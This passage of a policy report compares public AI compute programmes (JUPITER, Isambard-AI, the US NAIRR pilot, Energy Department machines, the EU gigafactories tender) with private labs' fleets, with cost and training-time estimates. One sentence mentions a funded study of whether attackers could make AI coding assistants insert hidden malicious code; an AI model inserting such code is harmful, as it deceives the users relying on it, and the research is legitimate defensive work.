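| JUPITER | 24,000 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Large gigafactory, second phase | 100,000 | 289 days | 1.6 years |
| The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra | 253,000 | 114 days | 229 days |

These times assume that the run uses the entire machine. Training at 8 bits could halve them if utilisation did not fall, which would reduce the larger run's times to those in the third column. JUPITER would still need more than three years, and by then the target would have grown by a factor of about 200 if the fivefold trend continued.

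A developer would not start a run that long anyway, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a competitor who waited a year or two could finish sooner. Private developers are also approaching a limit on run length. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and may stop adding to it after 2027. Developers would then have to use more chips at once or spread a run over several sites, and both options favour those who own large numbers of chips.

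A run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 694 million H100e-hours at 40% utilisation. At $1.50 an hour, it costs about $1 billion, and the larger run costs about $2 billion. A large government could afford either, but would find it harder to find a supplier with a quarter of a million unreserved H100e in one place.

### Experiments and customers

A public laboratory with a budget for only the final training run could not pay for the experiments needed beforehand. Epoch AI found that final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research compute spending. If that share still holds, a final run costing $1 billion to $2 billion implies total research compute spending of roughly $4 billion to $20 billion.

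A laboratory may use more computation for experiments even when its final training runs shrink. OpenAI used less computation for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more in total. OpenAI's research compute budget nearly doubled in 2025, to a projected $9 billion. A large fleet also lets researchers test many ideas in parallel. With a million H100e, a laboratory could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, according to Epoch AI. A team with one machine has to try its ideas one after another, and each failure delays the next attempt.

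Private laboratories cannot put their whole fleets into research because they also serve paying customers. A public research machine has none, so the fair comparison is with the half of OpenAI's 2025 compute that went to research and training, about 870,000 H100 equivalents. JUPITER has about a 36th of that and Isambard-AI about a 160th. If ministers also want the public machine to serve officials or hospitals every day, the planner has to subtract the compute for that work from the public total.

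In 2025 the need to serve customers limited the size of OpenAI's training runs. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" while users needed the same chips. By the middle of 2026, the chips that trained Astra probably made up less than a tenth of the company's fleet. OpenAI's fleet has grown enough to make such a commitment reasonable, and no public programme has had comparable growth.

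### The programmes side by side

The table applies steps one, two, three and five to the main public programmes. The gigafactory rows add up the tender's minimum sizes, so the winning bidders may build more. The public shares in those rows use the price of $1.50 an hour and assume that states contribute only the required match.

| Programme | Capacity (H100e) | Status and date | Share under public control |
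|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Isambard-AI | 5,400 | Running | All |
| UK: AI Research Resource after expansion | About 109,000, if "twentyfold" means 20 Isambard-AIs | Promised for 2030 | All, if the state owns the new machines |
| EU: JUPITER | 24,000 | Running | All |
| EU: seven gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 | Up to 18 months after contracts | About 30,000 (14%) |
| EU: seven gigafactories, second phase | 600,000 in total | Probably 2029 or later, subject to the next EU budget | Up to about 150,000 (25%), if the funds buy five years of time |
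| US: National AI Research Resource | No fixed fleet | Pilot since January 2024 | Whatever the partners lend |
| California: CalCompute | None yet | In law, not built | None yet |
| CERN for AI | None | Proposals only | None |

The American programme needs a different count because it borrows time on many machines. Adding up every partner's supercomputer would vastly overstate its capacity. It is better to divide the H100e-hours the programme grants each year by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. This gives the size of the machine that would supply the same computing time if it ran all year for the programme alone.

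Europe's plan is by far the largest in the table, but all seven gigafactories at their minimum size would together have slightly less compute than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five private developers, used at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the chip designer Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times the seven facilities' combined minimum.

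Operators may build more than the gigafactory minimums. In the second phase, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking expects medium facilities to supply 120 megawatts to their computing equipment and large ones 150 megawatts. At 945 H100e per megawatt, that would support roughly 113,000 and 142,000 H100e, about 50% more than the minimums. Because the public payments are capped, the extra chips would mostly serve commercial customers.

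### What could narrow the gap, and what will probably widen it

Chinese developers provide the best evidence that a smaller fleet can stay close to the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. That meets the working definition of "near the frontier", which is no more than about a year behind, at least for cyber skills. A public body could download such a model and adapt it for a small fraction of the cost of training one.

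That route would leave the public body dependent on a foreign company to keep releasing its weights, with no say in how the company trained the next model. More efficient training methods and distillation help a follower, but Mertens and colleagues found that better methods save far more compute at older levels of capability than at the newest. The Chinese effort is also large by public standards. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total supply at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is more than a hundred times JUPITER's capacity, although many companies share it. The figure includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it is higher than estimates of what they own.

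A government could also concentrate its resources on a single project. With every chip in all seven full-size gigafactories, that project could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 96 days if it could link the sites efficiently. With only the publicly controlled share of the chips, it would need a little over a year. The current plan, however, is to serve many users at separate sites.

A new national site would cost tens of billions of dollars. To be one year behind the leading private laboratories in December 2026, a public laboratory would need between 470,000 H100e, the capacity of the largest private site in December 2025, and 870,000 H100e, the amount OpenAI then used for research. The hardware alone for xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per H100e in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data centre with Huawei-designed chips that cost $6.4 billion for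 81,000 H100e, or about $79,000 each. At these prices, 470,000 H100e would cost roughly $16 billion to $37 billion. A buyer of current Nvidia chips would probably pay something near the lower figure, but would also have to hire researchers and replace the hardware within a few years.

Public buyers are entering the market at a bad time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. When chips and memory are scarce, suppliers have good reason to favour customers who order early and in bulk. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. That contract covers more capacity than the first phases of all seven gigafactories combined.

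Procurement rules do not allow a public body to move like that. Open competitions and audits protect taxpayers from bad deals, but they take time, and at fourfold annual growth each six-month delay halves the public share. A government can shorten the wait by renting capacity that is already running while it builds its own, or by agreeing options on later generations of chips to avoid a new competition for each one.

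Private growth will probably slow at some point. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI chips, which cannot go on for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two laboratories that start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, though Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

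Public programmes would remain far behind private laboratories even if the laboratories' growth slowed. Suppose OpenAI has 6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the full public share of the gigafactories, 150,000 H100e, becomes available at the end of 2029. That share would equal 0.04% of OpenAI's fleet if the fleet grew fourfold each year, and about 0.3% if it only doubled each year.

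## Lending pooled machines to researchers: the US National AI Research Resource

Federal agencies and universities lend time on machines they already run to the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has no supercomputer of its own. Companies add cloud credits and access to their models, and researchers apply for all of it through one website. NAIRR can offer each project only a little computing time, and its partners can withdraw what they lend.

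### From a $2.6 billion plan to a borrowed pool

Congress ordered a plan for the resource in 2020. The NAIRR Task Force, made up of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations, published it as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Federal agencies would spend $750 million every two years, or $2.25 billion over the six years, on new computers, data and software with a six-year life. An independent operator would receive $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators $5 million a year.

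If spent entirely on chips, each $750 million round would have bought about 21,000 H100e at the price xAI paid for Colossus, roughly $35,000 per H100e. That would have added nearly as much computing power as JUPITER has every two years. The Task Force also wanted at least one supercomputer able to train models with a trillion weights, so it intended to support more than small academic projects.

Congress did not pay for this plan. It usually has to authorise a programme in law and then appropriate money for it each year. NSF told prospective applicants in 2024 that NAIRR had no appropriation yet. Congress had still not fully authorised or funded it by June 2025, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). NSF started a pilot anyway in January 2024, using computers it already supported and resources its partners contributed. It announced the first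 35 projects that May.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF kept it going. In September 2026, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR Operations Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years.

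The terms of the competition, in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bar the centre from buying or operating the machines that researchers use, and from running competitions to choose which machines join the pool. The centre will build the portal, train and support users, and keep the partners working together. Its $7 million a year is little more than a tenth of what the Task Force budgeted for an operator. Even if the centre could spend all of it on renting chips, it would get only about 530 H100e at $1.50 an hour each.

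### How a researcher gets machine time

An applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages. About one page explains the scientific goal, another estimates the computing needed, for example in GPU-hours, and the rest covers the team and the support it wants. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the process. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and may reduce a project's allocation or move it to another machine. Applicants get a decision within three months, and successful ones wait another one to three weeks for access. They have 12 months to use their computing time and must make the results openly available.

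This is quicker than the Task Force's design, which had review panels meeting once a quarter. Beginners can also apply for a start-up allocation of up to three months on a single machine and get a decision in two weeks. Teachers apply separately. In one example from the guidance, a class of 150 students asks for 3,000 GPU-hours for its final projects.

Reviewers look for evidence that a team has already worked at a similar scale. This protects scarce machine time from waste, but it favours groups that have had access to large machines before. The start-up allocation helps newcomers qualify only for the smaller allocations, because a short test on one machine does not show that a team can manage several hundred chips.

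According to NSF, Nvidia offered the pilot $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. Voltage Park, a cloud company that joined later, is contributing a million GPU-hours. The frontier laboratories offered much less. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered model access to ten researchers working on climate change. For comparison, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026.

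### How much computing the pool provides

The usual figure for the pilot's capacity comes from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. It estimated that the pilot's six computing resources had a combined peak of 3.77 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision in April 2024, "the equivalent of approximately 5,000 H100 GPUs". That conversion assumes about 750 trillion operations per second per chip. The standard H100 has a peak of about 1,000 trillion, so the pilot's capacity was closer to 3,800 H100e.

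Summit, an old machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accounted for 87.5% of this capacity, and the laboratory planned to retire it in October 2024. The other five resources together came to less than 500 H100e.

Peak capacity also greatly overstates what researchers got, because these machines have many other users. CSET calculated that the time available to NAIRR projects on each resource added up to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 890,000 H100e-hours at full speed. That is equivalent to running about 100 H100e for a year, compared with the headline figure of 5,000. The estimate leaves out the companies' clouds and 750,000 GPU-hours or node-hours that weren't tied to a particular machine, so the true figure was higher, but not close to 5,000.

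By January 2026 Summit was no longer on the list, and newer machines had partly replaced it. Dahan and colleagues' slides show 1,360 H100-generation chips at five university centres. The older Nvidia chips on the list would bring the total to perhaps 1,800 H100e, about a third of Isambard-AI's capacity. Again, NAIRR projects get only part of the machines' time.

The largest group of modern chips was TACC's Vista, with 608. It falls well short of the Task Force's standard of a trillion-weight model. With 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, such a model takes

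C = 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and Vista would need nearly 16 years at 40% utilisation. A model that uses only a twentieth of its weights for each token would cut this to about nine months, but Vista would have to turn away everyone else in the meantime.

TACC's next machine, Horizon, will be much larger, with 4,000 Blackwell chips according to NVIDIA, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. It is part of a $457 million NSF computing facility that should begin operating in fiscal 2027, and it could train the full trillion-weight model in a little under a year. But it was designed for scientific modelling and simulation, and NAIRR users will presumably share it with many others.

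### What an average project receives

Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 266 projects with time on agency-supported resources by the end of March 2025. CSET's total is about 37,000 H100e-days, or an average of about 140 per project. The average is probably too low, because the two figures are from different dates and the pool has grown since.

The companies' credits give a rough upper limit on the computing time each user received. If researchers had spent all $44 million from Nvidia and Microsoft on chips at $1.50 per H100e-hour, and had split the time evenly among the roughly 900 teams and educators the pilot has served, each would have received about 1,400 H100e-days. The actual average must have been lower, because few small users pay bulk prices, Microsoft's credits also cover access to models, and some of the donated time went unused.

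A working estimate for the average grant is 300 H100e-days, or ten H100s for a month, but the true average could be half or twice that. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, this time is worth about $11,000. It is enough to adapt an open-weight model, or to train a small one and test it thoroughly. A training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly 200,000 such grants.

The pilot served about 360 teams a year, so on this estimate the whole programme is equivalent to about 300 H100e running all year. The estimate can be partly checked against two machines in Illinois, for which NSF paid for 272 extra chips. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* reports that these machines now give NAIRR projects 2.6 million A100-equivalent GPU-hours a year. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's speed, so this equals some 95 H100e running all year, which seems about right for two of the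 main machines in a pool of this size. JUPITER is about 80 times larger than the whole programme, and OpenAI used about 2,900 times as much computing power as the programme for research alone at the end of 2025.

Some grants are much bigger than the average. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests, and Antypas showed that the largest awards came through industry and the Department of Energy. Nvidia offered at least four DGX nodes for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a summary of a company post. At eight chips per node, the minimum is nearly 1,000 GPU-days. That is generous for a university group, but a frontier laboratory with a million H100e uses as much in about a minute and a half.

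Demand has exceeded supply from the beginning. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported NSF's director as saying, at the time of the first awards, that reviewers had approved 50 projects but the pilot lacked the resources for all of them. By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. Some of the others were no doubt weak or still under review. The figures also leave out people who never asked for a large machine because they could see that the pool had none to lend. Antypas said one lesson of the first year was that the biggest projects might need consortia, in which several groups apply together. That would be a good use of a small pool, since twenty groups may learn more from studying one large run together than from twenty separate small ones.

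### The larger machines at the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy has much more computing power than NAIRR but shares only some of it through the pool. It contributed time on the Summit supercomputer and access to experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Dahan and colleagues' slides list its main supercomputing centres, at Argonne and Oak Ridge, only as other places to apply.

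The department's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the two laboratories, according to a newsletter, *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*. The administration apparently wants to take this money from the Biden-era infrastructure act, since APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) describes a proposal to use $1.2 billion from that act for AI and quantum technology. This is only a proposal to Congress, so the sum does not show how much capacity is already running.

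At Colossus prices, $1.2 billion would buy about 34,000 H100 equivalents. The table compares this with the NAIRR pool, assuming 40% utilisation and every chip working on one job.

| Machines | H100e | Time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as the estimated time granted | 300 | 264 years |
| NAIRR pool in January 2026, if it had no other users | 1,800 | 44 years |
| Horizon | 10,000 | 7.9 years |
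| Seven Energy Department machines, if the whole $1.2 billion buys chips | 34,000 | 2.3 years |

The last row is too favourable to the department, because seven machines at two sites would not work as one. Cheaper chips would help a little. If an H100e now costs a third less than xAI paid, the same money buys 51,000 of them and the run takes about a year and a half. A public laboratory one year behind the leaders would need at least 470,000. The department could therefore use all seven machines to train a single model and still finish well behind, while displacing the scientific work that justified buying them.

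Any company that helps pay for such machines will probably want time on them in return. If it kept half, the public half would be 17,000 H100e and the run would take more than four and a half years. The contract should state each side's share and who has priority when the laboratory needs the whole machine, so that outsiders can tell how much public compute the money has bought.

The government's stated purpose is different. The Genesis Mission is a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) describes the agency's part as automated experiments, new research methods and very large scientific datasets for training AI. An AI system that excels at materials science or fusion could be very valuable without rivalling a general model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

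Machines on this scale would be much better suited to checking the laboratories' claims or running a fallback. The department and the National Institutes of Health also jointly lead NAIRR's work on secure computing, which evaluators need to handle dangerous capabilities or unreleased models.

### Money that depends on a yearly vote

NAIRR does not have a large protected budget. The NSF office that runs it spent $249 million on about 380 awards of all kinds in fiscal 2025 (NSF 2026). AAU, the association of leading American research universities, estimates that the whole agency spends about $700 million a year on AI research and infrastructure.

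A reported addition of $400 million for NAIRR in fiscal 2026 does not fit these figures. It would have more than doubled the spending of the office in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* shows that Congress cut NSF's total funding by $310 million, or 3%, that year. The $400 million may refer to a wider group of AI programmes, so planners should not count it as money for NAIRR chips.

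The 2026 cut was mild because Congress rejected a far deeper one and gave NSF 124% more than the President had requested. For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked to cut NSF's budget by 54.7%, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The same request sets aside $655 million for AI, close to present levels, so NAIRR might be largely protected even if NSF shrinks. Its users might not be, because an allocation provides machine time but not salaries, and a group that loses its grant has nobody left to run the experiments.

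The contract for ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on many of the same university machines, matters nearly as much. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) points out that ACCESS has funding only until 2027. NSF can damage NAIRR by letting the underlying services deteriorate, even if it keeps the operations centre going.

### Whether borrowing is a good bargain

Pooling existing machines lets a government provide computing quickly. NAIRR made its first awards about four months after launch, far sooner than a new data centre could open. It has reached all 50 states, and it lets researchers try several kinds of chip without buying any. Small grants can also support independent scrutiny. In one project from NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette investigated, without needing any company's approval, whether an attacker could make AI coding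 assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output looked normal.

The programme's weak point is its reliance on donated computing time. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues' slides listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud, which had been the most valuable gift to the pilot, as "on pause". Companies have less reason to lend chips when many customers want to rent them, so the donated pool is likely to shrink just as researchers find it hardest to pay for computing themselves.

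Donors also influence what researchers study. Anthropic tied its gift to climate research. OpenAI did offer credits for safety and evaluation, but a researcher who uses them to look for faults in OpenAI's models still depends on the company for access. As a partial remedy, NAIRR lets applicants who want only government machines ask to have their proposals hidden from the companies on the matching committee. This protects the proposal, but a developer can still refuse a researcher access to its proprietary models.

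NAIRR does well on public accountability for priorities and publication. NSF sets the research areas and answers to Congress, reviewers apply written criteria, and users have to share their results. It does less well on appeals, since the guidance for applicants describes none. The power to halt a dangerous training run hardly matters at this scale. But public control brings its own risk. Government Executive reported that NSF began terminating large numbers of grants in April 2025, after officials judged them too focused on diversity, and that some of these grants covered deepfake detection and other AI topics. Researchers whose findings might annoy a ministry therefore need protection from the state as well as from the donors.

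It is also hard to tell how much good the programme does, because NSF mostly reports how many projects it has supported. *After the Award* (2026), a study of ten routes by which academics get AI models or compute, warns that administrators may count an award as access even if the researcher never manages to use it. It proposes tracking each award through activation, regular use and published research. Antypas reported in 2025 that researchers were using 80% of the partners' resources, which is a good start but does not show how much of each resource they used. The operations centre has to write success metrics for NAIRR, and the most useful would be H100e-hours granted and used each year, by provider and by type of institution. These would show whether poorer universities are getting machine time as well as accounts.

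NSF could cheaply fix the worst of NAIRR's dependence on donors. Renting a reserved block of 2,000 H100e for a year at $1.50 an hour each would cost about $26 million, roughly a tenth of what the office in charge spent in fiscal 2025. The block would give NAIRR more than six times the computing time it now seems to hand out, and no company could pause it before the contract ended.

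## Buying time in private data centres: the EU's AI gigafactories

The EU already owns AI supercomputers, which it buys with participating countries through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU). The JU is setting up 19 AI factories to give start-ups and smaller companies free support, plus 13 "antennas" that complement them (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The factories' most powerful machine, JUPITER (about 24,000 H100e), is one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). More supercomputers are coming, including LUMI-AI in Finland, for which the JU and six countries are paying €388 million. The French state-owned company Bull will build it with AMD chips (Stanciuc, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned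 champion*, 2026).

The EU becomes a customer instead of an owner with the AI gigafactories. Private consortia will finance, build and run the sites, and the EU and its member states will promise to buy some of the computing time for five years. At plausible prices, the public money for the first phase would buy about as much compute across all seven sites as JUPITER provides.

### From five sites to seven

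The European Commission first proposed up to five gigafactories in 2025, as part of InvestAI, its initiative to raise public and private money for AI. Council Regulation 2026/150, adopted in January 2026, gave the JU the legal power to support them. As Open Future explains, the regulation allowed the EU and the states either to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or to guarantee to buy an equivalent amount of computing time. The JU chose the guarantee when it opened the tender on 30 July 2026.

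By then the plan had grown to seven sites, which the JU expects to be in at least seven countries. Lot 1 of the tender covers the four medium-sized sites and Lot 2 the three large ones. Having more sites probably makes it easier to persuade governments to pay, because more countries get one, but it also makes it harder to put enough chips in one place for a very large training run.

### How many chips a "100,000-chip" site needs

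The minimum for each large site is 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), which press reports often misread as 100,000 cutting-edge chips. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking counts each Nvidia GB200 as 3.44 H100e and each newer Vera Rubin chip as 7.26, so a bidder could reach the minimum with about 29,000 GB200s or fewer than 14,000 Vera Rubins.

The JU's unit also differs from Epoch AI's, which rests on 8-bit speed. The JU calculates a score for each numerical precision from two limits on a chip's performance:

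P = 1 / (1 / (I × B / f) + 1 / C)

C is the chip's arithmetic speed at that precision, B is its memory read speed, I is a fixed number of operations per byte, and f is a constant of 0.001. The slower of the two limits influences P most. The JU then averages the scores with fixed weights of 35% for 16-bit arithmetic, 37.5% for 8-bit, 22.5% for 4-bit and 5% for 32-bit, and divides the result by the H100's score of 501.

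The formula's weight for 4-bit arithmetic favours newer chips, which are very fast at 4 bits, while the H100 gets no credit for it. With Nvidia's published speeds in the formula, 4-bit arithmetic contributes about 1.0 of the GB200's score of 3.44. Without it, the score would be about 2.4, close to Epoch AI's 2.53.

The JU's choice is reasonable for a site that will mostly run finished models, because 4-bit arithmetic is most useful there, but it overstates the sites' capacity to train models. A large site that met its full minimum of 100,000 with GB200s would have about 74,000 H100e on Epoch AI's measure, and a medium one about 55,000, or 2.3 times as many as JUPITER. If the operators install GB200s, comparisons with OpenAI or Anthropic that use the tender's minimums without adjustment will overstate Europe's capacity by about a third.

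### The money, and how much of it is firm

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum at opening | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum at full size | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU payment, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Member states' payment | At least as much as the EU | At least as much as the EU |

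The EU's payments total €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Matching money from the states brings the total to about €10 billion. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) misleadingly described nearly that amount as available. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted that only about €1 billion was committed.

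The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament still have to agree. The EU must also set up a successor to the JU and approve the spending each year. Bidders have to submit a binding roadmap to full size, but the EU's payment for that expansion is only an estimate. A careful lender will probably value a gigafactory on its first phase alone.

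The EU may also pay no more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, which includes chips, networking, storage and basic software but not the building or the running costs. To receive the full €1 billion over both phases, a large site would need €5.9 billion of computing infrastructure. The JU estimates that an entire gigafactory will cost "at least" €4 billion to €5 billion. Even if a €5 billion project spent everything on computing infrastructure, the EU could pay only €850 million.

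The cap also limits the share of the machine that the public can control. Let K be the cost of computing equipment per H100e and p the price of an H100e-hour. If the states match the EU exactly, the largest public share over five years, or 43,800 hours, is

share = 2 × 0.17 × K / (43,800 × p)

If equipment costs the roughly $35,000 per H100e that xAI paid for its Colossus machine, and one euro is treated as one dollar, the share of computing time is about 14% at €2 an hour and 18% at €1.50. Building a larger site does not raise the share. At these equipment prices, the cap rules out buying about a quarter of seven minimum-size gigafactories, which the full €10 billion would otherwise seem to cover at €1.50 an hour. A state can pay more than its match to get extra time, but the extra payment must comply with EU state aid rules.

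### What €400 million buys

At €2 per H100e-hour, the €400 million of firm public money for a large site buys 200 million H100e-hours. That is enough to run about 4,600 H100e around the clock for five years (43,800 hours), or 11% of a site with 40,000.

The result depends on the price, which the winning bids will set. If prices for long contracts have risen by 30%, as hourly GPU prices had by May 2026, the 2025 figure of $1.50 is now about $1.95, so €2 is a reasonable assumption.

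The JU divides the services it is buying into three layers. Layer 1 gives expert users the machines themselves, Layer 2 adds a managed platform for building and adapting models, and Layer 3 offers finished models and other AI services. In a large site's first contract, 60% of the public time goes to the first two layers and 40% to Layer 3. In a medium site's contract, the split is even. The authorities may shift either split by up to 10%. One of the JU's scoring examples uses invented prices of €2.00 for Layer 2 and €2.80 for Layer 3, which would average €2.32 with a large site's 60/40 split.

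| Assumed price per H100e-hour | Hours for €400 million | H100e running for five years | Share of a 40,000 H100e site |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.50 (top of the 2025 range) | 267 million | 6,100 | 15% |
| €1.95 (after the 2026 rise) | 205 million | 4,700 | 12% |
| €2.00 | 200 million | 4,600 | 11% |
| €2.32 (the invented mix of services) | 172 million | 3,900 | 10% |

First-phase funding for all seven sites totals €2 billion, including matching funds. At €2 an hour for each H100 equivalent, that buys time on about 23,000 H100 equivalents, slightly less capacity than Europe already has in JUPITER.

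It's also very little for training a frontier model. Five years of public time at a large site would cover less than a third of a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the authorities gave up every other use, their 200 million hours would give them all 40,000 H100e for 42 days a year. A run of that length would reach about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a thirty-fifth of the estimate for today's largest runs. A European company could still build a useful specialised model with that much compute.

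Renting these hours is probably more expensive than buying the hardware. At €2 an hour, one H100e costs €87,600 over five years. Buying it at the Colossus price would cost about €35,000, and powering it for five years would add about €7,600 at €0.12 per kilowatt-hour. The other half of the rent has to cover the building, staff, software, borrowing, unsold hours and profit. A public owner would also have to pay for most of this, but it could borrow more cheaply and would need no profit. LUMI-AI costs nearly the same as the public commitment to one large gigafactory, and the public will own the whole machine at the end.

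The off-take contract has advantages, though. The public pays nothing until the site has passed a technical audit and opened, so the consortium bears the risk of construction delays and cost overruns. The operator also has to find the other 89% of its customers, whereas taxpayers bear the whole loss if a public machine sits half empty.

It protects the public less well against changes in price. Bidders name a price for each type of chip that holds for the whole contract, which is good for the public if rents keep rising and bad if they fall. For the second phase the JU will adjust the price per unit of performance:

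new price = old price × (0.2 + 0.8 × inflation × rents)

Here "inflation" is the ratio of the new to the old index of electronics and energy prices, and "rents" is the same ratio for the public hourly prices of three recent chips. If the index rose by 5% and the hourly prices by 30%, the public would pay 29% more. Yet the JU also promises that the price per unit of performance will not exceed the original. The formula and the promise conflict when rents rise, so the contract should state which takes precedence.

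### Who controls a gigafactory

Every bid must name a coordinator that has its seat in the EU and is controlled by EU entities or citizens. The JU defines control broadly, so a foreign company can have it through majority ownership, veto rights, influence on the board, or commercial and financial links. The coordinator must actually lead the project, and the contract may have to end if an ineligible foreign owner takes over. A hosting entity in an EU country runs the site, and its staff or the coordinator's must do the critical technical work inside the EU.

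These rules still allow companies from the United States, Britain and many other countries to join a consortium. American cloud companies can also be anchor customers, whose services need not meet the sovereignty conditions. But the operator has to screen users across the whole site, including the customers of an American cloud company that rents part of it.

A Public Governance Body will oversee each site. Its approval is required for major changes in ownership, finances or purpose, and for any access agreement with a foreign entity that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy. It will also monitor who uses the site, but if it finds the screening too weak, it may only "suggest additional measures". None of these powers would let it halt a dangerous training run. It also has no say over what commercial customers train, unless the case involves a foreign user or a change of purpose.

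Public authorities decide how to use their share, roughly a tenth of each site, so the programme serves public priorities fairly well within that share. It is less suited to large training runs, because operators promise an undivided block of capacity only on a "best-efforts" basis. An operator whose chips are all under contract to paying customers could probably refuse without breaking its promise. A reserved period each year, with a fixed date and number of chips, would be more useful to a public laboratory than a few extra percent of capacity.

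The rules would only partly protect European users from a shutdown like that of Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the US government told an American cloud company to cut off foreigners, customers using that company's part of the gigafactory could lose their service. The public share would keep running under European operators, but the hardware would still depend on American suppliers for spare parts and later generations of chips. The JU encourages but does not require European chips in the second phase, and every chip in its published list of scores is an American design. It also expects a European-controlled software stack, but only by the fourth year of operation, which leaves one year of the first-phase public contract.

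The scoring gives bidders a modest reason to do better than this. "EU added value", which covers European technology and strategic autonomy, makes up 6% of the final score, while price makes up 25%. A bid that earns only the minimum on EU added value loses 2.5 points out of 100 compared with a perfect one, as much as a bid priced 11% above the cheapest. Security and local operation also count towards the technical score, so the weight of sovereignty is somewhat higher than 6%. Even so, a consortium will often improve its chances more by cutting its price than by adopting more European technology.

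### The bidders and the deadlines

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026. It later moved the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November it extended the deadline for Lot 1 again, to 4 February 2027, explaining that member states needed more time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. Lot 2 kept the December date. Everyone who had already started or submitted a bid for either lot had to enter it in the system again.

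The extension exposes a weakness in the funding model. The EU can't release its money unless at least one state matches it, so a consortium with land, power and investors may still have to wait for a national parliament to approve the matching funds. Lot 1 now has a little under eleven months between its deadline and the end of the EU's current budget period, which should be enough to sign contracts but leaves less room for another delay. The JU had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, which now looks optimistic for the medium-sized sites.

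Several groups have announced an interest:

| Group | What it has announced or what the press has reported |
|---|---|
| AI Gigafactory Northern | A joint bid by Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda |
| Deutsche Telekom | A contender in July, but its chief executive has since set conditions |
| Schwarz Digits | A contender in July |
| Polarise | Plans to bid as part of a consortium |
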